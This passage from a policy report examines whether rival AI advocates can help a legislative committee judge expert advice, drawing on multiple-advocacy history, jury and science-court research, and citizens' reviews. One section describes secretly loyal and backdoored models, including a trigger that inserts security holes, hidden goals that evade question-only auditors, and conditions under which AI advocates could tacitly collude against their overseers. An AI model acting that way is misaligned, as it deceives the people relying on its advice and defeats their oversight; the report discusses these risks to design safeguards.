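Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, come closer to testing error-catching. They had AI models propose evidence for and against 300 factual claims, and a separate auditor decide which evidence to accept. The choice of auditor strongly affected the outcome, but using one from another model family did not make the verdicts more reliable. Verdicts were right 77% to 81% of the time whichever auditor the researchers used. The models were fairly small, but the result is a good reason not to treat the use of a different company's model as proof of an independent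 check.

### Interests that rival vendors share

Advocates from rival vendors may both leave out a flaw they detect, because companies that compete for customers can want the same thing from a legislature. In the economic models, a second adviser with the same bias adds little. The clearest case is a bill to regulate AI. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. However, the institute campaigns for stricter rules, and a company's lobbying is not evidence that its chatbot gives slanted advice. Staff could test for a slant by rewriting an AI bill to regulate medical devices instead and checking whether the systems raise the same objections.

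AI companies also share an interest in pleasing the government. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, points out that the US executive branch grants or withholds export licences for the chips these companies depend on, enforces competition law and buys their products. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them worth up to $200 million each. If two vendors' systems debated limits on the president's powers before Congress, both vendors would have a reason not to offend the White House.

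The main risk discussed in the commentary is a *secret loyalty*, in which someone trains a model to advance a person's or organisation's interests without telling its users. This differs from a *backdoor*, which makes a model misbehave only in response to a specific trigger. In one backdoor experiment, researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024.

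Questioning a model may not reveal such training. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams that succeeded had access to the model's internal workings and training data. The team that could only question the model failed, and a committee would normally be in the same position.

A second vendor offers some protection against a secretly biased model. If someone at one company had secretly trained its model to favour a construction firm, the rival's model would probably not share that loyalty and could attack the slanted estimate. A second vendor would offer much less protection if someone had influence over both companies, or if both had trained on the same tainted documents from the public internet. The foundation therefore wants Congress's own evaluators, independent of the executive branch, to test the models that government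 offices use.

### When collusion is hard

Advocates might also cooperate to mislead the judge. Some researchers think very capable AI systems would act together against the people supervising them, so it is hopeless to have them check one another. But Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced AI, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that collusion depends on conditions people can control. The table applies his conditions to the committee's debate.

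| Collusion is harder when | The committee's debate |
|---|---|
| Many systems would have to take part | There are only two advocates |
| One defector is enough to defeat it | Either advocate can expose the other |
| The systems have different histories and aims | The vendors and assigned sides differ, but the training may be similar |
| The systems can communicate only through narrow channels | They must read each other's arguments, but staff can prevent private messages |
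| Each decision stands alone | Staff can start every debate without any memory of earlier ones |
| The systems know little about their circumstances | Staff can conceal which company's system is on the other side |

The committee can easily meet most of these conditions, but the number of advocates and the similarity of their training are harder to change. Two systems that reason alike may both stay silent on a point without communicating, if each can predict that the other will let it pass. Drexler's approach relies on differences between systems, and the studies of shared errors suggest that those differences are smaller than one would expect from the number of companies.

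He would use several different critics, any one of which could expose a deception. Adding a third adviser may help more against collusion than against honest mistakes, because a deliberate deception fails as soon as one capable critic refuses to go along with it, while an extra adviser may simply make the same mistakes as the others. In Kohli's panel, going from five models to nine added only about 0.2 of an independent vote because the extra models mostly made the same errors.

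Shared ignorance is probably more common than collusion among today's commercial systems. The transcript looks the same either way, because neither advocate mentions the closed quarry. The committee can protect itself against both problems by checking a few of the points on which the advocates agree.

### Two vendors or one model on both sides

A committee could save trouble by having one model argue both sides in separate sessions. The two advocates would then be equally persuasive, whereas systems from different companies rarely are. But any secret loyalty in the model would affect both sides, as would most gaps in its knowledge.

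*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of how many errors are found when the second reviewer is the same model and when it is a different one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items (code, tutorials and scripts), each with five planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 64 of the 150 errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. If the two models' misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors, but both missed 65.

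GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors, almost as many as the mixed pair's 82, on the 29 pieces where Song could compare them. Two reviews by Claude shared 52% of their combined findings, compared with 46% for a review by each company's model. Song also could not check the records of Claude's reviews against its original output. The study is therefore modest evidence for using a second vendor, though the same model was clearly of some use as its own critic.

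The case for a second vendor is stronger for numerical estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors in two estimates had a correlation of 0.91 when the same model produced both and 0.59 when different models did. By Kohli's formula, two cost estimates from one model are worth about 1.05 independent estimates, and two from different models about 1.26. A committee should not be very reassured in either case if both systems estimate that the levee will cost $400 million.

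Choosing models for their differences can make a group less accurate. It is easy to find a system whose errors differ from those of the best models, because a much worse system makes many errors that they don't. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of weaker ones. In one of their two tests, however, a vote that included the weaker models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok without them. In *SLMJury*'s debates about whether an answer was correct, the best group of different models scored 3.3 points lower than its strongest member alone, while the best group of copies of one model scored only 0.8 points lower than that model alone.

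Two strong systems from different companies are therefore a better choice than a strong one and a weak one, and staff can test the pair before relying on it. Suppose they plant 100 errors in old cost studies and each system misses 20. If the misses are independent, both systems should miss about 4 of the same errors. If they miss 15 of the same errors, the second system catches only a quarter of what the first overlooks, and the committee might do better to hire an engineer than to pay for the second system.

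## Rival advocates and devil's advocates in executive decisions

Leaders have long had human advisers who overlook the same things, because they read the same reports, share the same assumptions and know what their superior wants to hear. Since the 1950s, several governments have tried to make advisers disagree usefully, and psychologists have tested some of the methods on small groups.

### Multiple advocacy and its manager

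The best-known method is *multiple advocacy*, which the political scientist Alexander George proposed for American foreign policy in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). George accepted that government departments will disagree. If nobody manages the disagreement, they settle it by bargaining, and the strongest department may win whatever the merits of its case. George wanted the president to hear a balanced debate instead.

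Debate between rival advocates requires advisers who really hold different views and are roughly equal in competence, information and influence. Influence includes access to the president, responsibility for carrying out a policy, and allies in Congress or the press. The president has to take part, and there must be enough time for argument and reply.

These conditions rarely arise without help, so George wanted the national security adviser, the president's chief aide on foreign policy, to create them as a neutral manager, or *custodian*. *The National Security Advisor and Staff* (Burke 2024) lists the custodian's six tasks: balance the advisers' resources, strengthen the weaker advocates, bring in new people to argue for unpopular options, open extra channels of information, arrange independent checks of assumptions, and watch for signs that the process is going wrong.

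Suppose a public works department with forty engineers wants a levee, while a housing office with two employees wants to buy out the houses at risk. A custodian might lend the housing office an engineer. If nobody wanted to argue for the buyout, the custodian would find someone who did.

George thought the custodian should not also advise the president on policy, defend policies in public, protect the president's political interests or carry out decisions. Each of these jobs could give the custodian a reason to favour one side.

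He also identified nine malfunctions in past decisions about military commitments and interventions. The president and his advisers may agree too quickly on what the problem is. They may debate too narrow a range of options, or nobody may speak for an unpopular one. Advisers may settle their differences privately and bring the president a unanimous recommendation. They may all believe he has to face a hard decision, yet none tells him. He may depend on a single channel of information, or on a plan whose assumptions only its supporters have checked. He may hear one adviser's doubts and never ask anyone qualified to look into them. Or he may be so impressed by a consensus that he doesn't ask how firm it is or how his advisers reached it.

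Two opposed AI advocates would prevent only some of these problems. In a debate about whether to build a levee, one side argues against it, but nobody may argue for a buyout instead. Human advisers sometimes leave out serious alternatives on purpose. George's notes to *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* describe officials who surround the option they prefer with "straw man" alternatives that no president would choose.

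### Whether a neutral manager can have enough influence

In a reply published with George's article, Destler (1972) doubted that a custodian would have enough influence to do the job. A national security adviser is powerful largely because the president wants his opinion. If he gives none, cabinet secretaries may see little reason to let him reorganise their debate.

Robert Cutler, President Eisenhower's national security adviser, came close to George's ideal almost twenty years before George described it. According to Burke, Cutler chaired a board on which departments prepared papers for the president's weekly meetings. Any member could insert a disagreement into a report in his own words, and the others could not edit it out. Cutler kept the discussion on track and generally did not offer his own opinions. He could do this because Eisenhower wanted such a system and regularly attended the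 meetings. A Senate subcommittee later criticised the system as slow and prone to compromise.

President Kennedy abolished the board, and the role changed. Recordings from the Cuban missile crisis show his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, mostly giving his own views rather than testing other people's. Under President Johnson, Bundy's memos on Vietnam sometimes favoured the courses he preferred. Most later advisers have combined management with advice, and some have done it well. Brent Scowcroft, who served two presidents, told Burke that colleagues accept an adviser's opinions once they trust him to present theirs fairly.

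*The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, a 1988 thesis by Moens, examined four decisions from President Carter's first two years, including the response to the fall of the Shah of Iran. Moens found George's principles sound but disagreed with the strict ban on the custodian giving advice. When Carter's advisers already agreed, the system did not produce a range of options, and the custodian could improve the debate by joining it. He thought the system broke down when the custodian restricted the flow of information and opinions.

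Destler's problem would be easier for a custodian of AI advocates, because a chatbot can't refuse to cooperate or complain to the president. Committee members can still do either, so a clerk who tells the chair that the case against her levee needs more time will need some protection.

### Ford's Economic Policy Board

President Ford used a similar system for economic policy. In September 1974 he created the Economic Policy Board, chaired by Treasury secretary William Simon. L. William Seidman ran it with a small staff that included Roger Porter, who later wrote a book about the board, *Presidential Decision Making* (1980). According to Pfiffner (2005), Porter compared multiple advocacy with two other ways of organising advice: "adhocracy", in which a president hands out tasks as problems arise, and centralised management by White House staff.

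Porter's system depends on an "honest broker" with no department to defend. As Time magazine summarised it, the broker collects advice from every department with a stake in a decision and helps reduce it to the main arguments and options. The president then hears a few senior advisers debate.

The board's staff was too small to do all the analysis, so it relied on the departments for much of it. Any cabinet member could attend when an issue affected his department. In Syers's *Interview with L. William Seidman* (1985), Seidman could remember only one important economic decision that the board had not made, a final tax cut. He also remembered the board meeting daily, but according to the Ford Library's guide to the *L. William Seidman Files*, it met three or four times a week, and Ford attended about one of those meetings. Every quarter the board also reviewed the economy with outside economists,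 who could challenge assumptions that the departments shared.

Burke counts Porter's book as early evidence that honest brokers improve decisions. The book is good evidence that busy cabinet members will take part in such a system if the president uses it to make decisions. It is weaker evidence that Ford made better decisions as a result, because Porter was assessing a board he had worked for, and nobody could observe how Ford would have handled the same economy without the board.

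### Three exercises in organised disagreement

In 1953 Eisenhower had to choose a long-term policy towards the Soviet Union. He had campaigned as a critic of containment, the previous administration's policy of stopping Soviet expansion without trying to reverse it. In Project Solarium, three teams spent several weeks preparing rival cases. George Kennan, the diplomat who had first proposed containment, led the team that defended it. The second team proposed drawing a line around the Soviet bloc and threatening general war if Moscow crossed it. The third argued for "rollback", an effort to weaken the Soviet Union's control over countries it already dominated.

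The teams presented their cases to Eisenhower and his senior officials at an all-day meeting in July. The policy he approved that October was still based on containment and relied heavily on the threat of nuclear retaliation, so it drew on more than one team's work. Eisenhower had assigned each team a position, but Kennan was defending his own idea. The president was also an experienced general who could judge much of what he heard. Some historians suspect that he had already rejected rollback and used the exercise mainly to persuade his administration to agree.

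The Team B exercise of 1976 was much less balanced. Critics believed the CIA was underestimating Soviet nuclear forces and intentions. George H. W. Bush, then CIA director, let panels of outsiders examine the same intelligence as the agency's analysts, who became known as Team A. The most controversial panel, under the historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

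The organisers had chosen Pipes's panel largely from people who already thought the CIA too complacent. No panel argued that the agency was overestimating the threat. When the two sides met, mostly younger analysts represented the CIA, and they did badly against prominent and experienced opponents. No neutral judge ruled on the dispute. Accounts of the dispute soon reached the press, and opponents of arms control used the panel's conclusions to support their case.

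Some of Team B's claims proved badly wrong. The team suggested that the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had fewer than half that many. In 1989 the CIA found that its own estimates had also overstated how fast Soviet strategic forces would modernise. On that question, the missing third team might have been the most useful one. Debate can make an estimate worse if the only challenger pushes it further in the wrong direction.

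Israeli military intelligence has a small, permanent unit whose officers argue against the main analysts' conclusions. It was set up after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise in October 1973. Military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, and analysts had explained away signs to the contrary. The unit is known by an Aramaic phrase that means roughly "the opposite is more likely", and its officers can send their papers directly to senior decision-makers.

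Readers of those papers have to judge them without a formal debate, and may have good reason to be sceptical. If the main analysts answer yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, a unit that always argues for the opposite answer will be wrong 95% of the time, and a busy minister may stop reading its papers. The Israeli unit still existed in October 2023, when Hamas's attack took Israel by surprise. A devil's advocate is therefore not a sufficient safeguard, but the unit may still have been useful, since nobody knows how many smaller errors it had prevented.

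### What one case can show

A single case can show that a procedure is practical and how it can fail. Solarium shows that a head of government can find a day to hear three worked-out arguments, and Team B shows what can happen when one side chooses the challengers. Neither can show how much the procedure improved or harmed the decision, because the same leader never faced the same choice without it.

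Eisenhower decided against sending American troops to Vietnam in 1954, and Johnson escalated the war there in 1965. Burke and Greenstein found that an honest broker contributed to the first decision and was absent from the second. Pfiffner cites a memo in which the head of the CIA reported that Johnson "wanted no more divisions of opinion". But Eisenhower and Johnson also differed in military experience, and by 1965 the United States was much more committed to South Vietnam. Any of these differences might explain the decisions.

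George judged the 1954 debate unusually vigorous and effective, but he added in a note to the article that none of the participants had an adequate analytical basis for what they said. An army study of what intervention would require may have come too late to affect much of the debate.

Studies of larger sets of cases support the same conclusion as the Vietnam comparison. Burke cites a study of nineteen international crises and another of ten, both of which found the fewest signs of defective decision-making under Eisenhower. But historians usually write about crises knowing the outcome, and may look harder for mistakes when a decision ended badly. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), in which George and Eric Stern reviewed three decades of research, concludes that practices associated with multiple advocacy had improved decisions and uncovered avoidable errors. It also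 acknowledges that governments had applied the method unevenly, which makes it hard to evaluate.

### Experiments with assigned critics

In experiments, unlike in historical cases, researchers can give some groups a critic and leave others without one. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) asked each group to use one of three methods to recommend a strategy for a company described in a written case.

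In *devil's advocacy*, one half of the group wrote recommendations and the other half criticised them. The first half then revised its work until both halves could accept it. In *dialectical inquiry*, the second half reversed the first half's assumptions and built a rival plan on the reversed ones. The two halves then debated until they agreed on which assumptions to keep and what to recommend. The *consensus* groups discussed the case freely until they agreed.

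Judges rated the assumptions and recommendations from both kinds of organised conflict above those from consensus, and rated the assumptions from dialectical inquiry highest. Members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to work together again and more accepting of the decision. The ratings measured how good the work looked to experts, since nobody could carry out the strategies to see which succeeded.

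Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with advice from an unchallenged expert. People did better with devil's advocacy than with the expert alone, but dialectical inquiry had no clear overall advantage over the expert. This tentatively suggests that an AI opponent should concentrate on flaws in the levee analysis. A complete rival plan gives the committee a second set of assumptions to check, although it may be the only way to get an option like the buyout considered.

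Laboratory groups also differ from governments in who makes the decision. George discussed a 1965 experiment by Joseph Bower with 58 simulated investment committees of three Harvard business students each. The committees decided by majority or unanimous vote, and severe conflict could stop them from reaching agreement. George suspected that a leader who listened and then decided could keep the benefits of conflict without the deadlock. A president or minister is such a leader, but a legislative committee is closer to Bower's groups, so it may gain less from a debate that hardens its members' positions.

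### Dissent that people believe

A devil's advocate may be less effective than someone who really disagrees. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared groups in which one person sincerely held a minority view with groups in which someone was assigned to argue the same view as a devil's advocate. In different versions, the other members knew that the devil's advocate privately agreed with the assigned view, knew that she disagreed with it, or did not know what she thought. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of the three kinds of devil's advocate.

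In the version where the devil's advocate was known to believe her case, being assigned the role seems to have weakened her effect. People may treat objections as part of a game once they know someone has been told to make them. A related experiment from the same year found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more reasons for the view they already held. Both experiments measured the thoughts and solutions people produced, so they don't show how often a group would pick the wrong cost for a levee.

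Johnson's debates about Vietnam suggest how this can happen in government. George Ball, a senior State Department official, sincerely opposed escalation, but his colleagues came to treat him as the official devil's advocate. James Thomson, who had worked on Asian policy in the White House, called this "domestication". Ball could feel he had done his duty and the others could feel they had heard the opposing case, while the escalation continued. A committee that holds an AI debate could reassure itself in the same way, particularly if the chair had already decided about the levee.

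George and Stern were somewhat more positive about devil's advocates. Their review found that the practice helps to some extent against excessive agreement, despite serious difficulties in using it. An assigned critic is better than none when nobody present disagrees, but having one is a poor reason to exclude someone who actually disagrees.

### How AI advocates fit George's conditions

AI advocates can meet the condition of equal resources more easily than government departments can, because the committee controls what each advocate receives. Neither advocate has a personal friendship with the chair or runs a department she depends on. Differences in persuasive skill remain, especially between models from different vendors, and a custodian would have to test for them.

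AI also makes it easier to find an advocate for an unpopular option. In George's account, which draws on Destler's research, the main supporters of American biological weapons in the late 1960s were a specialised branch of the army, but neither the secretary of defense nor the secretary of state would accept the political damage of proposing to give the weapons up. The question reached President Nixon only after the White House began ordering formal studies of policy options. Vice-President Hubert Humphrey reportedly lost his place in President Johnson's inner circle for some months after he opposed the bombing of North Vietnam. An AI system would face no such penalty for arguing against a weapon or a levee.

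An AI advocate can also keep arguing a minority position without tiring, and it can prepare a case in minutes. This speed only partly helps meet George's requirement of enough time, because officials still have to read and think about the arguments. A committee learns something when a human opponent finally concedes a point, but an AI system instructed to oppose the levee may keep objecting after its good arguments have run out. Its instructions should therefore allow it to concede individual points.

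Assigned AI advocates do not meet the condition of real differences, because the committee's staff choose their positions and their knowledge may overlap heavily. Debate can still help, since debates between two copies of one AI model have made human judges more accurate. But the judges in those experiments had little reason to defend a decision they had already made in public. A committee that has promised to build a levee might find it easier to dismiss an AI it assigned to argue against the levee than an engineer who actually opposes it.

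An advocate's objection is also less informative when the advocate has no career at stake. Suppose a committee thinks a levee design is as likely to be safe as unsafe. The county's engineer, who would risk her job by objecting, would object half the time if the design were unsafe and 5% of the time if it were safe. If she objects, the chance that the design is unsafe rises to 91%, even before she explains why. An AI system assigned to oppose the design will object either way, so the fact that it objects leaves the chance at 50%, and the committee can learn only from its arguments.

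Departments know things from experience that an AI system may not find in any document. They also have to carry out the decision, which gives them reason to consider whether it will work, as well as to protect their budgets. Schweiger and colleagues found lower acceptance of decisions after organised conflict, which could be damaging in a cabinet whose members must then put the decision into effect. Even when AI advocates do the arguing, the human officials on the losing side still have to accept the result.

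The custodian should be a person with no stake in the levee and no ties to either vendor. An AI system could suggest missing options or flag an assumption that only one side has checked, but it might share the advocates' blind spots. The custodian also has some control over the agenda and the wording of the question, so neutrality matters before the debate as well as during it.

AI may be most useful in George's system as staff for people who really disagree. The housing office's two employees could use an AI system to examine the levee's cost estimates and prepare their case for the buyout. The public works department would have the same help, but its forty engineers probably need it less. The committee would then hear from advisers who know the town and believe what they say, and there would be less of the imbalance that George wanted the custodian to correct.

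## Courts, citizens' assemblies and other lay judges of experts

Laypeople had to choose between rival engineers long before AI systems gave advice. In 1781 an English court heard a dispute over whether an embankment had ruined the harbour at Wells, in Norfolk. By the third trial, two years later, eminent engineers were testifying on both sides under vigorous cross-examination. Scientists still cannot say for certain who was right. Judges and jurors still decide such cases, and panels of voters and legislative committees also have to judge between experts who disagree.

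### Partisan and neutral lawyers in the laboratory

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker compared two ways of informing a court. In an *adversarial* procedure, a lawyer for each side finds and presents the evidence. In an *inquisitorial* one, the judge or a neutral investigator finds and presents most of it.

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), Lind, Thibaut and Walker had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers. The case was about whether a man was justified in stabbing a friend who had attacked him. The students bought facts from the experimenters at a rising price, then chose which ones to pass on to the judge. Half were partisans, whose reward depended partly on winning. The experimenters told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision.

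Partisans searched harder only when they were losing. When three-quarters of the facts they found hurt their client, they bought about 26 facts each, compared with about 20 for neutral students who saw the same mix. Whatever the mix, partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their side. The table shows the share of facts reaching the judge that favoured side A.

| Who presented the evidence | 25% of facts found favoured A | 50% favoured A | 75% favoured A |
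|---|---|---|---|
| Two neutral lawyers | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Two opposed partisans | 36% | 50% | 64% |
| A partisan for A and a neutral lawyer | 33% | 60% | 88% |

Two opposed partisans made a lopsided case look closer than it was. If the evidence is three to one against a levee, a committee that hears opposed advocates may think it is less than two to one. Lind and colleagues saw some value in this, because the first facts anyone finds may be unrepresentative, and the losing side's extra search corrects for that. But when the first facts are representative, the stronger side looks weaker than it should. Opposed partisans also didn't give the judge more facts overall, since each pair presented between 18 and 20 different facts on average, whichever roles its members had.

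A committee should be most wary of hearing one partisan and one neutral adviser, since the partisan gained a 60–40 advantage from balanced evidence under that arrangement. This would happen if a construction company brought its own AI system and the committee's staff supplied only an impartial one.

Diamond and Zeisel's 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book describes another experiment, on prejudice. Some participants first read a series of cases in which the conduct at issue had usually been unlawful. Everyone then received 50 facts about a new case, half pointing each way. The earlier cases swayed verdicts less when two opposed presenters divided the facts between them than when one person presented them all. Whoever spoke last also had more influence, so it may help if different groups of aides hear the AI advocates in different orders.

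That prejudice had formed only a few minutes earlier. A legislator who has campaigned for a levee has a much stronger one, and hearing both sides may even reinforce it. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) describes a classic study in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies with opposite findings about whether it deters crime. Each group was more convinced by the study that supported its view, and the groups ended up further apart.

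Thibaut and Walker also asked which procedure seemed fair. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany preferred the adversarial one. People in a dispute were more satisfied if there were two lawyers, their own lawyer was on their side and they had chosen that lawyer themselves. Observers cared only whether there were two lawyers. Members of the public watching a debate between AI advisers would be observers, so they might think it fair even if the chair had picked both systems and given one of them poor instructions.

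Diamond and Zeisel doubted that the experiments could show which real legal system is better. French and German courts also have opposing lawyers, and the main difference is that the judge asks most of the questions. They thought some of the experimenters' inquisitorial procedures were parodies. They also pointed out that a real lawyer has many clients and may neglect a losing case instead of working harder on it. An AI advocate has no other clients, but it might not search harder when it is losing unless it is instructed to.

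Arguing for one side can also change what the advocate believes. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of psychological research on lawyers, suggests that playing a partisan role makes people see the evidence as more favourable to their side. If AI systems have a similar tendency, that is another reason to ask a system for its own recommendation before assigning it a side.

### Whether cross-examination exposes weak evidence

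In court, cross-examination means questioning the other side's witnesses. Popular culture and legal doctrine both treat it as a way to detect lies, but Griffin (2024), in *False Accuracy in Criminal Trials*, argues that it has limits and hidden drawbacks. For a committee, a sincere expert with bad evidence is a greater danger than a lying one, and experiments on that problem are not very encouraging.

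In one study Hans describes, cross-examining an expert did not make students playing jurors any better at telling sound research from unsound. In another, by Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera, members of the public read expert evidence of high or low quality, and some also heard an opposing expert. The opposing expert made them more sceptical of the first whether the research was good or bad. If an opposing advocate has the same effect on a committee, members will reject more levee studies, both sound and flawed.

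Specific objections may work better than general ones. Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett found that a defence expert could cancel out the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by testifying that the print in the case was too poor to judge, or that it excluded the defendant. Testimony about the general error rates of fingerprint analysis had less effect. This suggests that an adviser who says "the quarry has closed" should persuade a committee more than one who says "cost estimates are often wrong". But in a similar experiment on firearms, testimony about the limits of the method did reduce the prosecution expert's influence.

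Legal training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* summarises a 2019 study in which 111 judges and 95 lawyers considered an expert's testimony based on an intelligence test. The test's validity and reliability made no difference to their decisions, or to those of mock jurors.

Sometimes nobody points out an expert's mistake. *Redesigning the Science Court* (Sevier, 2014) recounts the English trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died. An expert witness took 1 in 8,543 as the chance of one unexplained infant death in such a family, squared it and told the jury that the chance of two was 1 in 73 million. This calculation is valid only if the deaths are independent, and shared genes or surroundings may make a second death more likely. According to Sevier, no juror, lawyer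 or judge caught the error at the time. Clark spent more than three years in prison before a court overturned her conviction. The jury could probably have understood the mistake if a statistician had explained it, so the advocates were at least as much at fault as the people judging them.

Studies of real juries are more reassuring. In a large American study from the 1960s, judges reported the verdicts they would have given, and these matched the jury's in 78% of trials. In this and later studies, judges and juries disagreed about as often in complex trials as in simple ones, which suggests that jurors' failure to understand the evidence is not the main cause of disagreement. But agreement doesn't prove that the verdict was right, since judges may misunderstand science too.

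Jurors also pay attention to substance. Arizona lets jurors submit questions, and in 50 civil trials there they asked expert witnesses 257 questions. Fewer than 6% were about credentials or experience, and a third were about causation. Committee members could likewise write down questions for a clerk to put to both AI advocates.

The legal scholar Richard Lempert examined 13 complex jury trials and judged 11 of the verdicts at least moderately defensible. The mistakes he found often began with someone other than the jurors. In an asbestos case, the jury awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the sickest one, because the defence called no witness to explain that the disease varies. In a case about polluted groundwater, jurors gave inconsistent answers because they had misread a question on the verdict form and the judge's explanation was confusing. Staff should therefore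 test the exact wording of the committee's question on people who haven't worked on it.

Deliberation seems to help jurors more than a short online chat helped people judging AI debates. Hans and her collaborators tested people's understanding of DNA evidence before and after they deliberated as a jury, and those with the least formal education gained the most. Jurors have to reach a verdict together and can explain the evidence to one another.

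### Experts questioned together

Some courts now question rival experts at the same time, which lawyers call *concurrent expert evidence* or "hot-tubbing". The practice developed in Australia. HSF Kramer's *Concurrent expert evidence hot tubbing recommended as optional procedure* (2012) explains that the experts take the oath together and the judge chairs a discussion between them. They can question each other, and the lawyers can join in when the judge allows it. When one expert makes a doubtful claim, another who understands it can therefore respond immediately, instead of a lawyer responding hours later.

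English courts have had the power to order opposing experts to give evidence together since 2013. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, asked judges, lawyers and experts for their opinions of the practice. It reported in 2016 that the practice improved the quality of expert evidence, focused attention on what was in dispute and helped judges decide. The law firm Stewarts noted that lawyers had nevertheless shown little interest in it, and the Law Gazette noted that it did not necessarily cut costs. The participants' satisfaction is some evidence that the practice works, but people who questioned a single AI adviser also felt more confident without becoming more accurate.

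The method would suit AI advocates, which can reply within seconds and don't need to save face. The chair could stop the exchange once both advocates had identified the same disputed figure, and ask each what evidence would change its answer. But the chair would have more influence than in an ordinary debate, and one who wants the levee might cut off the advocate arguing against it.

### The science court

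In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed that scientists should judge factual disputes that mattered to public policy. At the time, governments relied mostly on advisory committees, whose members often had preconceived ideas and little public accountability. Under Kantrowitz's proposal, as Jurs (2010) describes it in *Science Court*, someone would separate the scientific question from the moral and political ones, nobody would act as both judge and advocate, and the results would be public. In 1975 Kantrowitz added that the advocates would cross-examine each other.

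President Ford's administration set up a task force, chaired by Kantrowitz, which published a detailed plan for a science court in 1976. The court would invite interested groups to propose cases and would choose advocates from them, much as a government chooses contractors. The judges would be capable scientists from neighbouring fields, who could follow the arguments but had no part in the dispute. Their opinion would list the statements nobody contested, their findings on contested ones, and the points on which there was no basis for a finding. It would not recommend a policy, as Kantrowitz (1977) emphasised in *Science Court Experiment*, and would leave politicians to decide what to do about the facts.

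More than 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Virginia that September, and the task force intended to run a test case but never did. Political support declined after Ford lost the November election. The most serious attempt to hold a science court came in 1977, when Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, tried to use one in a dispute over a high-voltage power line. The court was to consider whether the line endangered health and safety. Farmers had other reasons to oppose it, and observers disagreed about how much the health question mattered to them. The court never met. Banks, who had been heavily involved in the dispute, concluded in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* (1980) that the idea was "profoundly naive".

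Critics objected most to separating facts from values. The physicist Barry Casper argued that choosing which factual questions are significant already requires value judgments. If the levee committee sends only the construction cost to a science court, it implicitly gives less weight to the farmland that the levee would cut off. Even a correct answer could then push the debate in one direction. Casper also thought that facts matter to a policy only in combination with other considerations, so a procedure that excluded the others was the opposite of what the public needed.

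Other critics doubted that the court could find suitable judges, because a scientist who knows enough to follow a dispute has probably formed an opinion on it. Some argued that adversarial procedure rewards winning more than finding the truth, and that an official verdict could give a weak finding false authority and discourage further research.

The sociologist Allan Mazur, a member of the task force, saw that the burden of proof poses a difficulty because it is very hard to show that something has no effect. His example in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values* (Mazur, 1981) was the claim that drinking five gallons of apple juice a year is harmful. An AI advocate could similarly claim that the levee will worsen flooding downstream, and its opponent could never rule this out completely. The committee has to say beforehand how much evidence it expects, and from which side.

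In 1978, Thibaut and Walker wrote that a scientist, or a panel of scientists, should decide questions of science. Sevier suggests that the public never accepted the science court because its designers pursued accuracy at the expense of letting people feel heard. In his experiments, people preferred a court that combined adversarial and inquisitorial features, and thought it more accurate and more legitimate. These results show what people would accept, but they are not evidence that such a court would be right more often.

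*Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise* (Caudill, Collins and Evans, 2024) proposes giving lay judges the easier task of finding out what most scientists in a field think. A committee could ask both AI advocates for evidence of what most engineers believe about a type of embankment. This would help less with the price of clay from one quarry, because there is no scientific consensus on it.

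### Voters who question both campaigns

Oregon has used ordinary voters as judges since 2010. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, about two dozen voters, chosen to represent the electorate, spend five days on a single ballot measure. They question the campaigns for and against it, along with other experts. Then they write a statement for the official voters' pamphlet, giving what they consider the most important facts and the best arguments on each side. Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues, in *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review*, regard this link between a small panel and the whole electorate as the review's distinctive feature.

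Gastil and colleagues (2023) pooled survey experiments on 13 such reviews, in which 10,872 registered voters judged a total of 82 factual claims. People who read a panel's statement knew more about the policy than those who didn't, and the effect was larger among people with more faith in deliberation. The researchers found little evidence that readers accepted only the facts that suited their side, which is encouraging given the death-penalty study.

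The experiments measured how well the statement informed its readers. They did not compare the panel with another way of establishing the facts, such as asking a neutral agency, so they can't show that hearing from opposed campaigns made the panel more accurate. Still, they support the idea that laypeople can listen to partisans for a few days and write something useful to people who weren't there, such as other Oregon voters. A legislator who has no time to hear a debate is in much the same position as those voters.

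Oregon's reviews have been weakened by their dependence on private funding. The Scholars Strategy Network, through which academics write for policymakers, notes this dependence and says that a proposal in Massachusetts would have paid for similar reviews from the state budget. A panel that judges advice for a legislature should probably not rely on donors who may have an interest in its verdict.

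### How citizens' assemblies choose their witnesses

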